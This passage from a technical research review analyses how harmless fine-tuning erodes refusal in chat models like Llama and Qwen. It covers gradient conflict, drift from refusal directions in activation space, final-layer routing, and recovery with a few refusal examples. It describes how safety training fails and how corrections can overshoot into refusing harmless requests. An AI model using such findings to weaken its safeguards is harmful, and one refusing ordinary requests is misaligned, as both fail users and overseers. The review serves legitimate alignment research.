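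*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative dot products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. The average can still be close to zero, because two unrelated gradients have a negative dot product about half the time. Frequent small conflicts would roughly cancel against the steps that happen to strengthen refusal.

Guo and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama on two sets of 100 Alpaca examples, each chosen for having the least conflict by a different measure. Harmful compliance reached 52.7% with one set and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. In the version with 10,000 extra refusals, one low-conflict set led to more harmful compliance than random examples did (70.6% against 63.4%). A lack of conflict at the start is clearly not enough to preserve refusal, but conflict probably does affect how much refusal a model loses. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy,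 Abbas and colleagues (2026) made models safer by removing examples whose gradients resembled those of unsafe replies.

One reason could be that gradients change as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, developed a theory of how training can start out harmless to refusal and then bend towards the weights that refusal depends on. Suppose a model has one weight, a, that matters for a helpful task, and another, b, that matters for refusal. Let the loss on the helpful task be

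L = −a − 0.1ab

At the start, a and b are both zero. The slope with respect to b is −0.1a, which is also zero, so the first step changes only a. Once a reaches 1, the slope with respect to b is −0.1, and training begins to change b too. Refusal then weakens, even though the two tasks did not conflict at first.

Springer and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the damage early in training grows at least in proportion to

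λγ²t⁴

where t is training time, γ measures how strongly the helpful loss bends training towards the sensitive weights, and λ measures how sharply refusal depends on them. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The theory fits the LoRA results for Llama, where refusal survived 100 examples but not 5,000. Any account in which damage builds up would fit them too, though. The proof also assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained to refuse, and it applies only while the weights remain close to their starting values.

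### Drift away from the refusal region

The second explanation concerns activations instead of weights. Wollschläger and colleagues had found cones in activation space whose directions control refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) located one of these cones in the original chat model, then tracked three quantities during further training.

Alignment is the cosine between a harmful request's activation and its projection onto the cone's directions. Rotation measures how far the cone's directions have turned when the researchers locate them again in the trained model. Interference is the share of the change in activations caused by training that falls along the original directions. The table shows three checkpoints for Llama 3.1 8B.

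| Checkpoint | Alignment | Rotation | Interference | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The activations also became less evenly spread within the cone. On average, the strongest of four directions carried 31% of the total in the original model and 53% after training. Asif and Amiri call this distortion and argue that it makes refusal more brittle because refusal then relies on fewer directions.

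These trends appeared as the model lost its refusals, but they don't show that drift caused the loss. They also come from training on harmful answers, which directly contradict refusal, so training on harmless data may have different effects. An alignment of 0.91 means that a few directions held about 83% of the activation's squared length, which seems too much for refusal alone. The directions may include something common to all requests, and alignment scores for harmless requests would help show whether they do.

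Asif and Amiri's training method, RefusalGuard, provides more direct evidence. It freezes the model's weights, trains small edits to the activations, and penalizes edits that move activations along the refusal directions. They compared it with LoRA on harmless mathematics, medical and general instruction data. Across three sets of harmful requests, Llama complied with 33% to 40% after LoRA and 4% to 6% after RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the new tasks was about two percentage points lower with RefusalGuard.

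If the penalty produced this difference, movement along the refusal directions must be part of how harmless training weakens refusal. But the difference could also come from the fact that LoRA changes weights while RefusalGuard edits activations, and Asif and Amiri did not test RefusalGuard without the penalty on harmless data. They varied the penalty in a separate test, where a moderate one cut harmful compliance from 41% to 12%. So the penalty can protect refusal, but it is unknown how much of the benefit on harmless data comes from it.

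Drift was greatest at layer 16, halfway through the network, of the five layers measured, and was smaller by layer 24. If harmless training has the same effect, some of the damage occurs well before the output.

### Broken routing from recognition to output

Guo and colleagues instead locate the damage in the model's last layers. In their view, a chat model that has lost its refusals still represents a harmful request as harmful, but these layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. Their account would fit the evidence that base models can already recognise harm. Refusal training would then mainly teach the model to refuse when it recognises harm, and later helpful training would mainly undo that.

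Their argument begins with Fisher curvature, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the probability of a given set of replies. For a direction v in the space of weights, it is the average over the examples of

(g · v)²

where g is the gradient of the log probability of an example's reply. High curvature along v means that a small step in that direction changes the probabilities a lot. Suppose a model has two weights, and we compare two refusals with two science answers.

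| Replies | Gradients | Curvature along the first weight | Curvature along the second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Science answers | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |

In the two-direction example, the refusals have all their curvature in one direction, while the science answers have half in each. In the real chat model, the top direction in each part of the network held on average 49.1% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for refusals, and 27.1% for science answers. Guo and colleagues infer that refusal depends on relatively few directions, so a small change along them can disrupt it.

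But as the table suggests, curvature also becomes concentrated when replies are alike. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, many of which probably open in similar ways, while the science answers differ from question to question. In their one-shot study, Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient of a single general refusal largely shared its main directions with the average gradient of 256 refusals (an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete). This could be because refusal has a compact mechanism or because refusals use the same words. Measuring the curvature for harmless requests that all receive one stock reply would help distinguish these explanations.

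Guo and colleagues then measured sharpness, the curvature along the most sensitive direction. Refusal training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 Alpaca examples, it rose by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the MLP's output. It rose by a factor of only 1.2 for science answers in the model trained on science questions. They conclude that helpful training makes the last step of the refusal route fragile.

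The rise in sharpness could instead result from the lost refusals. The less likely a token is, the steeper the slope of its loss, and curvature depends on the square of that slope. If the probability of a refusal token drops from 0.9 to 0.67, the size of the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.33 and its square grows about elevenfold. Science answers stayed much more likely, so this effect would raise their sharpness less. The same reasoning could explain why sharpness fell during refusal training, since Guo and colleagues measured it on requests from the refusal training set.

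This can't be the whole explanation, because sharpness kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones. The helpful examples evidently affected the last layers differently. But the measurements don't show that the change in those layers stopped the model from refusing.

### The refusal signal and the final layer

Guo and colleagues next used the logit lens to see whether the model favours refusal or compliance at each layer. At the position just before the reply, they subtracted the score of the most likely compliance token from that of the most likely refusal token. In the model with 10,000 extra refusals, this margin became positive near the output. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

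They conclude that the refusal signal survives but compliance overtakes it. This is the study's best evidence that helpful training doesn't simply erase refusal. However, the analysis covers only harmful requests, and words that often begin a reply, such as "I" or "Sorry", may score higher deeper in the model whatever the request. If the refusal score rose just as much for a harmless question about photographs, the rise would not be a sign that the model had recognised harm.

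To test causation, Guo and colleagues ran the models from before and after the Alpaca training on the same harmful request. They then copied one layer's activation, at the position just before the reply, from the original model into the trained one. Copying the final layer's activation recovered 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin between the two models. They identify the final layer as the main cause of the change in behaviour.

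The result is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next token. Copying that activation would therefore restore the margin even if all the damage had occurred in the first layer.

The smaller effect of copying earlier activations is more informative, because it suggests that the trained model's later layers can produce a compliant reply even from an activation copied from the original model. But those layers also use activations at the other tokens of the request, which still came from the trained model, so refusal could have been weakened in earlier layers at those tokens. Swapping weights instead of activations would avoid this problem. If the trained model refused again when given the original model's last few layers, but still complied when given the original early layers instead, the change that weakened refusal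 would have to be near the end of the network.

The protective training methods don't settle whether sharpness is the main cause either. Guo and colleagues propose that LoRA works by limiting sharpness near the output, but they base this on harmful compliance staying low and don't report the LoRA models' sharpness. They also tried ASAM, a training method that guides the model toward flat regions of the loss. After 100 examples, it reduced harmful compliance from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen, but only from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama. If sharpness were the main cause, ASAM should have helped Llama more, unless it failed to flatten the layers that matter.

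### What a few refusals restore

Refusal comes back as quickly as it disappears. After training both models on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, they needed 50. So few examples seem unlikely to teach a model to recognise harm from scratch.

Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful compliance, with no further training. It fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still recognises harm. But Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in base models, and a model could do equally well on this test by simply continuing any apology. Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models still recognise harm, as they found that the harmfulness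 signal largely survives training on harmful answers.

Guo and colleagues did not report whether the recovered models refused harmless requests, so the 0% could partly reflect models that refused requests of all kinds. They checked general ability with MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy, but these tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a few fixed answers, so a model could do well on them and still refuse ordinary requests.

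Most of these scores held steady or improved during recovery, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was an exception. After full training on 5,000 examples and then recovery, the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals lost 10.6 points and the Qwen version lost 13.0. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the refusal direction favours negative answers, so the new refusals may have biased these models towards "no". A breakdown of the answers would show whether this happened.

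In their one-shot study, Zhang and colleagues restored refusal with a single refusal example. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on each of the three harmless tasks, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% without changing its scores on those tasks. A similar experiment with Llama 2 left its score for open-ended conversation intact, so these models weren't refusing everything. However, the tasks have little in common with harmful requests, and the study did not test borderline requests such as those in XSTest.

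In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tried to restore refusal in a damaged Llama 2 model by computing a weight correction from the refusal example and applying it at different strengths. Below a strength of 0.8, the model still answered many harmful requests. Above 1.2, it began to refuse so many harmless ones that its task score fell rapidly.

A shift in the model's general tendency to refuse could explain the loss, the recovery and the over-refusal. The Bayes' rule calculation for training on replies alone also applies here. Suppose the model multiplies its general odds of refusing by 20 when a request looks harmful and divides them by 20 when it looks harmless. Suppose also that later training changes the general odds but not the factor of 20.

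| Stage | General odds of refusing | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| After refusal training | 1 to 1 | 95% | 5% |
| After helpful training | 1 to 50 | 29% | 0.1% |
| After a few refusals | 1 to 1 | 95% | 5% |
| After too strong a correction | 20 to 1 | 99.8% | 50% |

The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well at every stage. Helpful examples lower the overall odds of refusal simply because none of their replies are refusals. If refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as work on shallow safety alignment suggests, making ordinary openings more likely could be enough to undo it. On this account, helpful training should also reduce over-refusal, as Bhalla and colleagues found when their preference data made models refuse fewer requests of every kind.

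The change in a model's general odds of refusing depends on the examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless examples matter most when they train a model to stop refusing in a way that generalises.

The quick recovery doesn't prove that any of the original refusal training survived. If base models recognise harm before seeing any refusal examples, ten refusals might work just as well on a model that never learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues started only from chat models, so they can't rule this out. Training a base model on the same helpful examples and then on the same ten refusals would test it. If the base model needed many more refusals to become equally safe, the difference would measure how much of the earlier refusal training survived.
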